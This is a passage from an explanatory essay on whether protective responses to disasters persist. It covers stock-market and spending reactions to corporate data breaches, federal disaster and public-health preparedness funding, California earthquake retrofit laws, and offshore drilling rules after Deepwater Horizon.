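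Professional investors react to nearby hurricanes too. *Saliency Bias In Mutual Fund Portfolios* (Alok and Kumar) found that fund managers close to a disaster zone held less stock in firms there than distant managers did, and that better information didn't explain the difference. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) found, using about 358,000 votes by institutional shareholders, that immediately after a hurricane, funds in the affected area became more likely to back environmental proposals at unaffected companies.

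A data breach can show a company that its defences are worse than it thought. Some lasting increase in security would then be justified, as it was for New York households who had wrongly believed their homes were safe from flooding. By contrast, a near miss, such as a hurricane that passes nearby, provides almost no new information about the risk.

### How share prices are used to measure the cost of a breach

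Most research on breaches measures what investors do, because share prices are public and security budgets usually aren't. The method is an event study with days instead of years. The researcher chooses an event window, the few days around the announcement, and estimates how the share price would have moved in those days without the breach. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βR_m)

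R is the share's actual return that day, and R_m is the market's return. The researcher estimates α, the share's usual daily drift, and β, its sensitivity to the market, from an earlier period. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) used the period from 100 to 8 trading days before the announcement.

Suppose a company has α = 0 and β = 1.2, so its shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. It announces a breach on day 0.

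| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.5% | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| 1 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.9% | −0.3% | −1.2% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.5% | −0.7% |

On day 1 the shares rise by less than expected, so the abnormal return is still negative. The cumulative abnormal return is the running total of the daily abnormal returns. If the company is worth $10 billion, a researcher who stops after day 1 estimates that the breach cost $120 million, and one who stops after day 2 estimates $70 million.

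### How much do investors react?

In an early study, *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) calculated that breached firms lost 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement, an average of $1.65 billion each.

Acquisti and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They collected 79 cases between 2000 and early 2006 in which a listed company exposed personal data, whether through hacking, carelessness or a stolen laptop. The average abnormal return was −0.41% on the day of the announcement and −0.58% over two days. By the third day, the cumulative abnormal return was no longer distinguishable from zero.

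A later study, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), covers only hacking and malware attacks that exposed personal information. It includes 307 such attacks on American firms from 2005 to 2017 and reports the share-price response to 165 of them. Share prices fell by an average of 0.84% over three days and 1.10% over eleven, so the fall did not reverse within a week of the announcement.

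More recent work doesn't settle the matter. Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues used a large international sample and found a fall of 0.25% the day after the event, which reversed in about two weeks. A 2025 study of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's systems and demand payment, found weak average effects that varied by industry, according to Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*

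| Study | Breaches | Shortest window | Longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | Internet security breaches | −2.1% (two days) | – |
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79 exposures of personal data, 2000–2006 | −0.41% (one day) | +1.3% (eleven days), not significant |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 attacks exposing personal data, 2005–2017 | −0.84% (three days) | −1.10% (eleven days) |
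| Akyildirim and colleagues | Large international sample | −0.25% (one day) | Reversed in about two weeks |

Some researchers report losses that last much longer. *Market Price Effects of Data Security Breaches* (Morse, Raval and Wingender, 2011) reports negative abnormal returns over several years, and The D&O Diary, a legal blog, describes a 2026 study in which breached companies lagged the market for long periods. Measuring returns over long periods is risky, though, because small errors in the expected return add up. If the estimate is too high by 0.02 percentage points a day, the error is 0.06 points over three days but about 5 points over a year of trading. Companies with weak security may also be badly run in other ways that hurt their shares.

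### Have investors become harder to shock?

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found that share prices reacted significantly less to breaches after the September 11, 2001 attacks than before. They suggest that investors had read about many breaches that did no devastating harm, and so lowered their estimate of the cost. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significant loss in share price on average, but larger losses during the dot-com boom than after it.

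The decline doesn't seem to have continued steadily. Acquisti and colleagues found no trend between early 2005 and early 2006, and the losses that Kamiya and colleagues measured in later years are about twice as large. Differences in the kinds of breaches studied could explain most of that gap. When Acquisti and colleagues looked only at breaches by hackers and insiders, the average one-day loss was 1.1%, close to Kamiya and colleagues' figure.

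New disclosure laws could also make investors look less concerned than they are. Of the 79 breaches, 51 were announced in 2005, which Acquisti and colleagues attribute to a California law that made companies report them. If such laws lead companies to report many minor breaches, the average loss falls even when investors react to each kind of breach as before.

Researchers disagree about which breaches cost companies the most market value. Gordon and colleagues found the largest losses when an attack made systems unavailable. Kamiya and colleagues found a loss of 1.1% over three days when attackers took financial information such as credit card numbers, and no significant loss when they didn't. Acquisti and colleagues found that the nine breaches affecting more than 500,000 people cost an average of 2.7% in one day, while those affecting fewer than 100,000 cost nothing. Nine is a small sample,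 but after controlling for other factors, breaches affecting more than 100,000 people cost about 1.2 percentage points more than smaller ones (p = 0.077).

### What happens to spending?

Mutallimov and colleagues matched 338 attacked American firms with similar firms in the same industry and compared their accounts over the four quarters after the quarter of the attack. Overhead, which includes salaries, legal fees and marketing, rose at the attacked firms relative to the matched ones.

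| Quarters after the attack | Extra overhead | Extra property and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 2.8% |

The rise in overhead is statistically significant in quarters 1 to 3, but the rise in property and equipment is significant only in quarter 2. The figures for quarter 4 could be the start of a decline or noise. Mutallimov and colleagues call the increases persistent, but a year is too short to tell. Firms were also still holding extra cash a year after a near-miss hurricane.

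These figures don't separate security spending from other overhead either. A company that spends $30 million on lawyers, letters to customers and advertising shows the same rise in overhead as one that spends the same amount on 150 security engineers.

Firms also responded differently to different types of attack. After data breaches, they borrowed or owed more and expanded their assets, which Mutallimov and colleagues interpret as paying for repairs and upgrades. After ransomware attacks, firms lost earnings but did not expand similarly. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues found that investment fell in the short run after attackers took financial information. But a firm can spend more on security while cutting investment elsewhere.

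Company accounts contain even less information about hiring and software updates. Researchers could count a company's job advertisements for security staff, or check the software versions on its publicly reachable servers to see how quickly it installs updates. They could compare both with those of similar firms for five years after a breach.

### Boards keep paying attention

The best evidence of a lasting response concerns boards of directors. Kamiya and colleagues compared firms that had lost financial information in an attack with similar firms that had not been attacked. They recorded whether the board or one of its committees explicitly monitored risks across the firm. In the year of the attack, the share of attacked firms with such oversight rose by 16 percentage points relative to the other firms. Two years later, this relative increase had reached 29 points.

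Part of this may be attacked firms catching up, since firms without a risk committee were more likely to be attacked in the first place and had more room to improve. The measure also records only whether a board has taken on the duty, not how much money or effort the firm then puts into it.

Still, it makes sense that oversight would outlast a cash reserve, because a committee keeps meeting until the board abolishes it, while a manager can spend the extra cash without anyone deciding that hurricanes are less dangerous.

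Boards also cut the share of their chief executives' pay that came from stock options, though total pay stayed about the same. The reduction was 4 percentage points in the year of the attack and 9 points two years later. Stock options reward risk-taking because they gain value when the share price rises but can't lose more than their value when it falls.

### Do rivals respond?

A breach at one company is a near miss for its competitors. Kamiya and colleagues found that rivals' shares also fell, by 0.37% over three days and 0.92% over eleven. Investors may have concluded that the rivals were vulnerable too, or that they would now have to spend more on security. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that shares of security companies gained 1.36% in the two days after a breach at another company, apparently because investors expected sales of security products to rise.

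None of this shows whether rivals spent more, or for how long. Dessaint and Matray's hurricane study design would suit this question well, treating rivals as the near-miss firms and comparing them with companies in unrelated industries.

### Promises and sales figures

Stated intentions are a poor substitute for measured behavior. In a 2005 survey that Acquisti and colleagues cite, consumers said they would turn away from companies that had exposed their data, but there was little evidence that they had done so. Managers who promise to put security first just after a breach may also mean it but not follow through.

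Figures from companies that sell security services need similar caution. Fortune (2017) reported an analysis by the technology firm CGI, which found that severe breaches cut share prices by an average of 1.8% "on a permanent basis". The analysis covered 65 companies breached since 2013, so "permanent" meant four years at most. CGI also chose severe breaches, and it had an interest in customers believing that breaches are expensive.

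### Equifax after 2017

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of about 147 million people. The hackers got in through a software flaw that Equifax could have fixed with an update available since March. The company's market value fell by roughly $5 billion within days, according to SecureWorld's *The True Cost of a Data Breach*.

By the summer of 2019, Equifax's share price was close to its level before the breach. That July, the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. The settlement also required a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years and yearly certification by the board. In a related settlement with consumers, Equifax agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years.

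Equifax's obligation to spend on security outlasted the fall in its share price. Because the spending was required, Equifax is a poor test of whether managers keep up security by choice, just as flood insurance is a poor measure of worry when people must hold it as a condition of federal aid. The company's spending after the requirement ends would be a better test.

The data broker ChoicePoint recovered faster. After criminals obtained the records of more than 163,000 people, its shares fell from $46.01 to $37.64 within weeks but were back at their old level a year later. It paid $15 million in penalties, about a tenth of its 2005 earnings.

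### Is a small loss a good reason to spend little?

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and a security programme would halve that chance. If a breach costs 0.4% of the company's value, or $40 million, the programme saves shareholders an average of $1 million a year. If a breach costs 2.1%, as Cavusoglu and colleagues found, the programme saves about $5 million a year. If the share price recovers in two weeks, shareholders who don't sell lose nothing, and the share price gives managers no reason to pay for the programme.

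Managers who let security spending fall may therefore be responding correctly to what breaches cost their firm. Gordon and colleagues suggest that investors could be right to expect small losses, because companies have become better at recovering from breaches and customers seem less inclined to leave.

The accounts fit this view reasonably well. For a firm with $500 million of overhead a quarter, the increases Mutallimov and colleagues estimate add up to about $120 million over the year after the attack. If the firm is worth $12 billion, that is 1% of its value, close to the falls in share price Kamiya and colleagues measured.

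Kamiya and colleagues think that breaches also damage a firm's reputation. Shareholders lost $104 billion in 75 attacks, and direct costs such as repairs and legal penalties made up only about 1% of that. But they chose these attacks partly because the share price had fallen. Share prices move for many reasons, so such a sample would show a large loss even if breaches did no harm. They also had direct cost figures for only 21 of the attacks, and effectively counted the costs of the rest as zero.

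Even an accurate share price leaves out much of the harm from a breach. Acquisti and colleagues note that a company may not bear the costs that fall on its customers, such as fraud and the time spent sorting it out. Security spending that makes sense for shareholders can therefore be far too low for everyone else, even if managers never forget a breach.

The average loss may also look small because the sample happens to include no rare disasters. If one breach in a hundred destroyed the company, those breaches would add one percentage point to the average loss, but a sample of 79 breaches would have a 45% chance of containing none of them.

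## Does public spending on preparedness last?

A government is supposed to consider everyone's losses, whereas a company can leave its customers to bear much of the cost of a breach. But elected leaders need votes, and American voters seem to reward disaster relief more than preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, calculate that from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief was mostly direct payments to people with losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness included flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes.

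### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra compared results from about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more in the previous three years. Leaving out some optional controls, their equation is

vote_ct = β₁ damage_ct + β₂ relief_ct + β₃ preparedness_ct + β₄ vote_c(t−1) + γ_c + η_t + u_ct

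The left side is the party's percentage of the vote in county c in election t. The terms γ_c and η_t control for county and year, as in Gallagher's flood study. Damage and spending are each entered as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so a county with no spending has a value of zero.

The estimate for relief implies that raising it from $1 to $10 per person gives the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote (0.454 times a 1.7 increase in the logarithm), at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero. Even the top of its margin of error implies a gain of only about 0.1 points from the same increase in spending.

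Voters responded to relief paid directly to individuals but not to collective relief such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid that way.

Relief also tends to go to the president's supporters. A county received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. The equation accounts for that previous vote, but it would still overstate the effect of relief on the vote if presidents favoured counties where their support was already growing.

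A typical disaster doesn't raise preparedness spending, even temporarily. When damage in a county was 1% higher, relief spending was 0.07% higher, but preparedness spending did not change detectably.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also tested whether counties that had received more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered less damage in the current one. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1% increase everywhere would cost $6.7 million and avoid about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent.

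Flood defences keep working after the next election. Healy and Malhotra assume 4% interest and 6% wear a year, so each four-year term's savings are worth about two-thirds of the previous term's. Valued at the time of spending, the $7.37 saved in the first term is worth $5.00, the next term's savings are worth $3.40, and the following term's are worth $2.30. Savings over all terms total about $15.

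The margin of error is wide: savings in a single term could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, though even the low figure would make preparedness worthwhile. The calculation also treats the estimate as a simple percentage effect, which is inaccurate where spending is low. Because the estimate is based on the logarithm of spending plus one, the effect of a 1% increase is about a third smaller in a county that spends $2 per person.

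Preparedness money often goes to places that have just had a disaster, and those places will usually have less damage next time with or without a new levee. Controlling for earlier relief and damage lowered the estimated effect from 0.134% to 0.106%. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $15 is an average. If governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will save less.

### Do voters really not care?

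Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they don't know about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% would prioritise prevention over relief and 20% would prioritise relief. Prevention had majority support even among Republicans and people who distrusted the government.

They also asked each respondent to rate four imaginary governors seeking re-election, who had or hadn't increased spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

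Supporting spending in a survey doesn't commit any money, so Gilens and colleagues also examined 11 state referendums from 1990 to 2022 that legislatures had put on the ballot solely to fund disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put the rate slightly below average. Some of the votes also followed a disaster. In 2006, for example, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood defences after a campaign that invoked Hurricane Katrina.

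These results are consistent with the county data, because survey respondents knew what each governor had spent, while few voters in a real election know how much their county received for flood planning. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), which found that state legislators typically think voters care more about relief than preparedness. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a new levee, and voters who don't hear about the levee can't reward the legislator for it.

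Support for prevention also fades somewhat. Gilens and colleagues repeated part of the survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent. Support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for more relief by 3.0, though people still put prevention first.

### Health grants since the anthrax attacks

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Congress passed a law on bioterrorism the next year, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began making large yearly grants to health departments. The programme, now called Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), pays for laboratories, disease surveillance, staff and exercises in 62 states, cities and territories.

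The table's 2002 and 2016 figures come from Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The 2003 and 2009 figures are CDC's, as given in the trade publication Domestic Preparedness. The 2013 figure comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The 2025 figure comes from *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), a briefing by Trust for America's Health, an advocacy group that wants $1 billion a year. The last column adjusts for consumer prices.

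| Fiscal year | Grants, in dollars of the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | $1,680 million |
| 2003 | $970 million | $1,700 million |
| 2009 | $689 million | $1,030 million |
| 2013 | $584 million | $810 million |
| 2016 | $651 million | $870 million |
| 2025 | $735 million | $735 million |

The 2003 peak probably includes $100 million of emergency money for smallpox vaccination, which CDC's *PHEP Timeline* lists as a supplement. Arizona's 2003 grant is 12% larger in a later CDC table (*Public Health Preparedness*) than in the HHS (2003) announcement, and an extra $100 million nationwide would raise the average grant by about 12%. Without the supplement, funding would have peaked in 2002.

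Without adjusting for inflation, the lowest figure is for 2013, ten years after the peak. That figure covers only money awarded to health departments, which is less than the full budget, so the full budget may have been lowest in another year. For 2024, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that CDC awarded $654 million, while Trust for America's Health puts the full budget at $735 million.

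After inflation, the 2025 budget was the lowest in the table. It was 13% larger than the 2016 budget in dollars, but prices had risen by about a third. Congress provided $735 million again in 2026, which was worth even less. At 3% inflation, a budget that stays the same in dollars loses half its value in about 23 years.

Even so, this funding has lasted much longer than the extra flood insurance people buy after a flood. The large grants began as a response to the 2001 attacks, and 23 years after the first of them, they were still 78% of their original size in nominal dollars and 44% after inflation. Memory of the anthrax letters doesn't fully explain this, because hurricanes, Ebola and COVID-19 gave Congress new reasons to keep funding the grants.

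The companion programme for hospitals shrank faster. Its budget was $515 million in 2003, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, and GAO reports awards of $240 million in 2024. That is a fall of roughly 70% after inflation.

It's harder to tell how much readiness was lost when funding fell. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* cites CDC's finding that nearly all health departments can now mobilise staff and distribute medicines in an emergency, which they couldn't before 2001. Plans and equipment can outlast the grant that paid for them. But GAO found that HHS doesn't collect information on whether health departments have the 15 capabilities it recommends, so nobody can compare their readiness with their funding over time.

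### "Panic and neglect"

Global health officials often describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak, lose interest when it ends and are unprepared for the next one. The PHEP grants fit this pattern only loosely. They jumped after 2001, then declined gradually but never fell back to their original level. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 and COVID-19 produced no comparable jump.

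Most of the money spent in a panic goes to responding to the emergency rather than preparing for the next one. In 2020 the CARES Act, the main COVID-19 relief law, provided more than $130 billion for hospitals and other health providers, when the yearly budget for hospital preparedness was $275.5 million. Congress intended the relief money to be temporary. Total health emergency spending would therefore rise and fall sharply even if no one had forgotten COVID-19.

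Communities can lose protection when temporary funding ends. A health department that uses an emergency grant to pay laboratory staff will lose them when the grant ends, unless it finds other money for their salaries. In 2025, HHS cancelled more than $12 billion of COVID-era grants, according to *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025). Health departments were using the grants partly to modernise data systems and laboratories. The grants would have ended eventually, but the sudden cancellation gave departments no time to plan. Courts halted the cancellations for those who sued.

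The shrinking value of the regular grants is clearer evidence of decay, because Congress had set them up to continue. Another clear example is the White House's global health security unit. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* recounts that President Obama created it in 2015 after the Ebola epidemic, and that it was largely gone by 2018, two years before the pandemic.

Funding can also stay level while the agency that runs the programme loses staff. The White House proposed cutting emergency preparedness funding by 52% for 2026, but Congress kept the PHEP grants at $735 million. CDC still lost about 3,600 employees, 28% of its staff, between late 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The president's 2027 budget again proposes less for state and local preparedness.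 In October 2026, Faust expected Congress to reject the wider plan to cut and reorganise HHS, as it had the year before (*The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*).

The main new international source of money for preparedness since COVID-19 is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts. It opened in 2022 and raised about $2 billion in its first two years, although the World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion a year in extra international funding. Forgetting can't explain the shortfall, because the fund was far too small from the start, when memories of the pandemic were fresh.

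### Grants for reducing disaster damage

Spending on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes followed a different pattern from the health grants. Healy and Malhotra report federal spending per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 prices.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without firefighting grants | Preparedness, with firefighting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
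| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell by two-thirds between the 2000 and 2004 elections, just as the health grants reached their peak. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Most of the new firefighting grants were also meant to prepare for terrorism. So a disaster can reduce protection against other dangers by drawing money away from that protection.

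One scheme that ended in that period was Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had started in the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. The scheme had helped to limit the damage there. Project Impact may also have been popular. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points better for them in counties with a project than in other counties, though Healy and Malhotra couldn't rule out other causes.

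Even protection that only has to be built once depends on people staying interested long enough to finish it, and large projects can stall before then. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, before the work was finished.

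After Katrina, Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop may overstate how quickly residents forgot the risk, because the second poll counted only first choices and some residents may have stopped worrying because repairs were under way.

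FEMA's largest recent programme to fund protection before disasters was Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which Congress authorised in 2018. Most earlier mitigation grants became available only after a disaster, whereas BRIC let states and towns compete for money every year. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the programme. A group of states sued, and that December a federal judge ruled the termination unlawful.

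BRIC was a lasting programme, so ending it would count as a loss of protection rather than the planned end of emergency aid. But forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the announcement came only about six months after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The administration had decided the programme was wasteful. BRIC depended on an agency whose leaders could change their minds at any time, whereas the Dutch Delta Fund reserves money for flood defences many years ahead.

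## What happens to safety laws passed after a disaster?

Unlike a yearly budget, most laws stay in force until someone changes them. Most people may keep obeying a law passed after a disaster, or lawmakers may repeal some or all of it. The law may also remain in force while its deadlines slip or officials enforce it weakly, in which case the protection comes late or never.

### California's earthquake laws

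In March 1933 an earthquake wrecked many schools in and around Long Beach, a few hours after the children had gone home. A month later California passed the Field Act, which requires the state to check the design and construction of public schools. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 ruptured the ground beneath buildings, and the next year the legislature banned developers from putting most new buildings meant for people on top of active faults. Both laws are still in force, 93 and 54 years later.

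These laws may have lasted because they apply mostly to new buildings. Making a school strong from the start costs less than strengthening it later, and nobody has to move out during the work. Laws about existing buildings have been less successful.

In 1986 California passed a law on unreinforced masonry buildings, which have brick or stone walls without steel to hold them together. Most were built before the mid-1930s, and the law came half a century after the Long Beach earthquake showed how dangerous they were. The law gave 365 local governments in the zone of highest risk until 1990 to list these buildings and set up a programme to reduce losses, but let each government decide what to require of owners. It carried no penalties, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that more than half of the cities had missed the deadline.

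Local programmes then expanded faster than owners made their buildings safer. The programmes covered over 94% of the unreinforced masonry buildings by 1995 (California Seismic Safety Commission, 1995). By 2000 they covered 96%, but only slightly more than half of the owners had done anything to reduce the danger (California Seismic Safety Commission, 2000). The commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006) reports that 98% of the 25,945 buildings were in programmes and 70% had been retrofitted or demolished. The results depended heavily on the type of programme.

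| Local programme | Buildings | Retrofitted | Demolished | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners must strengthen the building | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Owners must assess the risk and state their plans | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Owners receive a warning letter | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 87% |
| Other types | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 74% |
| No programme | 409 | 4% | 27% | 69% |

Compulsion probably explains only part of the gap between compulsory and voluntary programmes, since a city that takes earthquakes seriously is more likely both to choose a compulsory programme and to carry it out. Without Los Angeles, the rate for compulsory programmes drops from 87% to about 77%, still three times the voluntary rate. Los Angeles's own ordinance dates from 1981, five years before the state law, and the Los Angeles Business Journal's *City Sees Progress In Retrofitting of Critical Structures* reports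 that owners there had retrofitted or razed all but 13 of 8,268 masonry buildings.

By 2006 the work had slowed. Owners had dealt with 715 buildings in two years, and at that pace the remaining 7,801 would take another 22 years. In 2004, the commission had asked for the rest to be retrofitted within five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Budget May Doom Seismic Guidelines* (2004) explained that the legislature was unlikely to agree because the state would have had to pay local governments to administer the order and probably didn't have the money.

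Enforcement was weakest for the cheapest requirement, posting a warning sign at the entrance. The rule had no penalty at first, and by 2004 owners had posted signs on only 276 buildings. Two years after lawmakers added penalties, 758 buildings had signs, or about 3% of those on the list.

### Hospitals that can't close

After the 1971 earthquake, California also required new hospitals to be able to keep operating through an earthquake. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, it extended the requirement to existing hospitals in two steps. By 2008, their buildings had to be able to stay standing in an earthquake, and by 2030, they had to be able to stay in operation.

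The state repeatedly extended the first deadline. Many hospitals got until 2013 and then 2020, and a 2018 law gave some until July 2022 for a retrofit or January 2025 for a new building. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, a page from HCAI, the state agency that oversees hospital construction, lists 17 laws from 2000 to 2024 that changed or added to the programme, though not all of them moved a deadline.

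Still, most hospitals met the first standard. In autumn 2024, KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* reported that only about 20 facilities had a building that didn't meet it. But 674 buildings at 251 of the state's 410 hospitals didn't meet the second standard.

That year the legislature passed a bill to let any hospital apply for up to five more years to comply. No legislator voted against it, according to the California Hospital Association (2024), which had lobbied for the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower law for small, rural and struggling hospitals. A timeline that HCAI published in August 2026 still lists January 1, 2030 as the general deadline, with approved delays running to 2033.

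I think the penalty is part of the problem. A hospital that misses the deadline has to stop treating patients in the building, and no governor wants to close hundreds of hospital buildings at once. Owners who know this have a reason to wait. The retrofits are also expensive, averaging more than $92 million per building according to an estimate the hospital association paid for. Refusing an extension can work, though. After Newsom vetoed a special delay for Alameda Hospital in 2022, the hospital and its local health district used tax money to back a loan for a $25 million retrofit, which is due to finish in 2027.

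### Los Angeles acts 21 years later

In 2015 Los Angeles ordered owners to strengthen two more types of dangerous building: wooden "soft-story" buildings, whose ground floors are weak, often because they are mostly open parking, and older concrete buildings with poorly arranged steel in their frames. No major earthquake had struck the city since Northridge. The ordinance followed a report by Mayor Eric Garcetti and the seismologist Lucy Jones, according to the National Law Review.

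KFI AM 640's *14% of Soft-Story Structures Compliant With 2015 L.A. Seismic Retrofit Law* (2019) reported that by March 2019, owners had finished work on 14% of the soft-story buildings and none of the concrete ones. A later blog post by a building firm, Weinstein Construction's *WIDESPREAD SUPPORT FOR SOFT-STORY RETROFIT LAWS*, put the soft-story count at more than 8,600 of 12,400, or 69%. The true figure may be higher than the city's records suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) describes owners who lost tenants because the city wrongly listed their buildings as unretrofitted.

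Concrete buildings have a far longer deadline, 25 years from the day the owner receives notice. An owner notified in 2019 has until 2044, fifty years after Northridge. In 2019 the city also identified 21 of its own buildings that might need work and asked consultants to assess them, but no consultant made an offer, according to the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer. City engineers did the assessments instead and finished in 2023.

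### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The US Interior Department responded by breaking up the agency that had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated safety. By 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing and safety. The department later tightened the rules on controlling wells. The government has since reversed much of the reorganisation, but most of the rules remain.

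The interior secretary made the reorganisation by order. In Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013), former members of the commission that investigated the spill wrote that drilling had become "much safer", but complained that Congress had not written the reforms into law. In July 2026 another secretary issued a new order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which merged the leasing and safety bureaus.

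The department says it merged the two bureaus because they duplicated management and because the disaster came mainly from companies' operational failures, not the old agency's structure. It kept revenue collection separate and left the safety regulations in force. But reviews after the spill had found that safety took second place when one agency regulated everything, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators warned against the merger.

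The main safety rule, the well control rule, came out only in 2016, when few people were still thinking about the spill. It covers the design of wells and of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well when oil or gas surges up. In 2019 the first Trump administration revised 68 of the rule's 342 provisions and added 33, according to the Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019). The Biden administration restored several of the old requirements in 2023.

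Four-fifths of the provisions survived, but that fraction doesn't measure how much protection was lost, because a filing requirement counts the same as a valve that can stop a blowout. Under President Biden, the Interior Department said the 2019 changes had "weakened certain safety provisions" (*Interior Department Takes Steps to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards*). Companies could also get waivers from provisions that hadn't been repealed. The safety bureau had granted 1,700 waivers by May 2019, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

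Pressure to relax the rules continues. In February 2026 the department proposed changes to the well control rule, and in August, according to the Federal Register, it proposed changes to a separate 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

### Why organised industries win later

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar John Coffee (2012) describes a "regulatory sine curve" in which a financial crisis brings a burst of legislation, followed by half-hearted implementation, mild enforcement and finally cuts to the law itself.

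The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $50 million a year each and saves 100 million households $10 a year each. The households gain $1 billion a year and the banks lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each bank has good reason to spend millions on lobbying against it, while hardly any household would give up an afternoon to save $10. A crisis briefly changes this, because angry voters reward politicians who do the organising for them. The banks still have the same reason to lobby after the anger fades.

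Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, are especially hard to defend, and Coffee calls the issue a "political orphan". Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but they may side with the banks on this because stricter rules can mean fewer loans and jobs.

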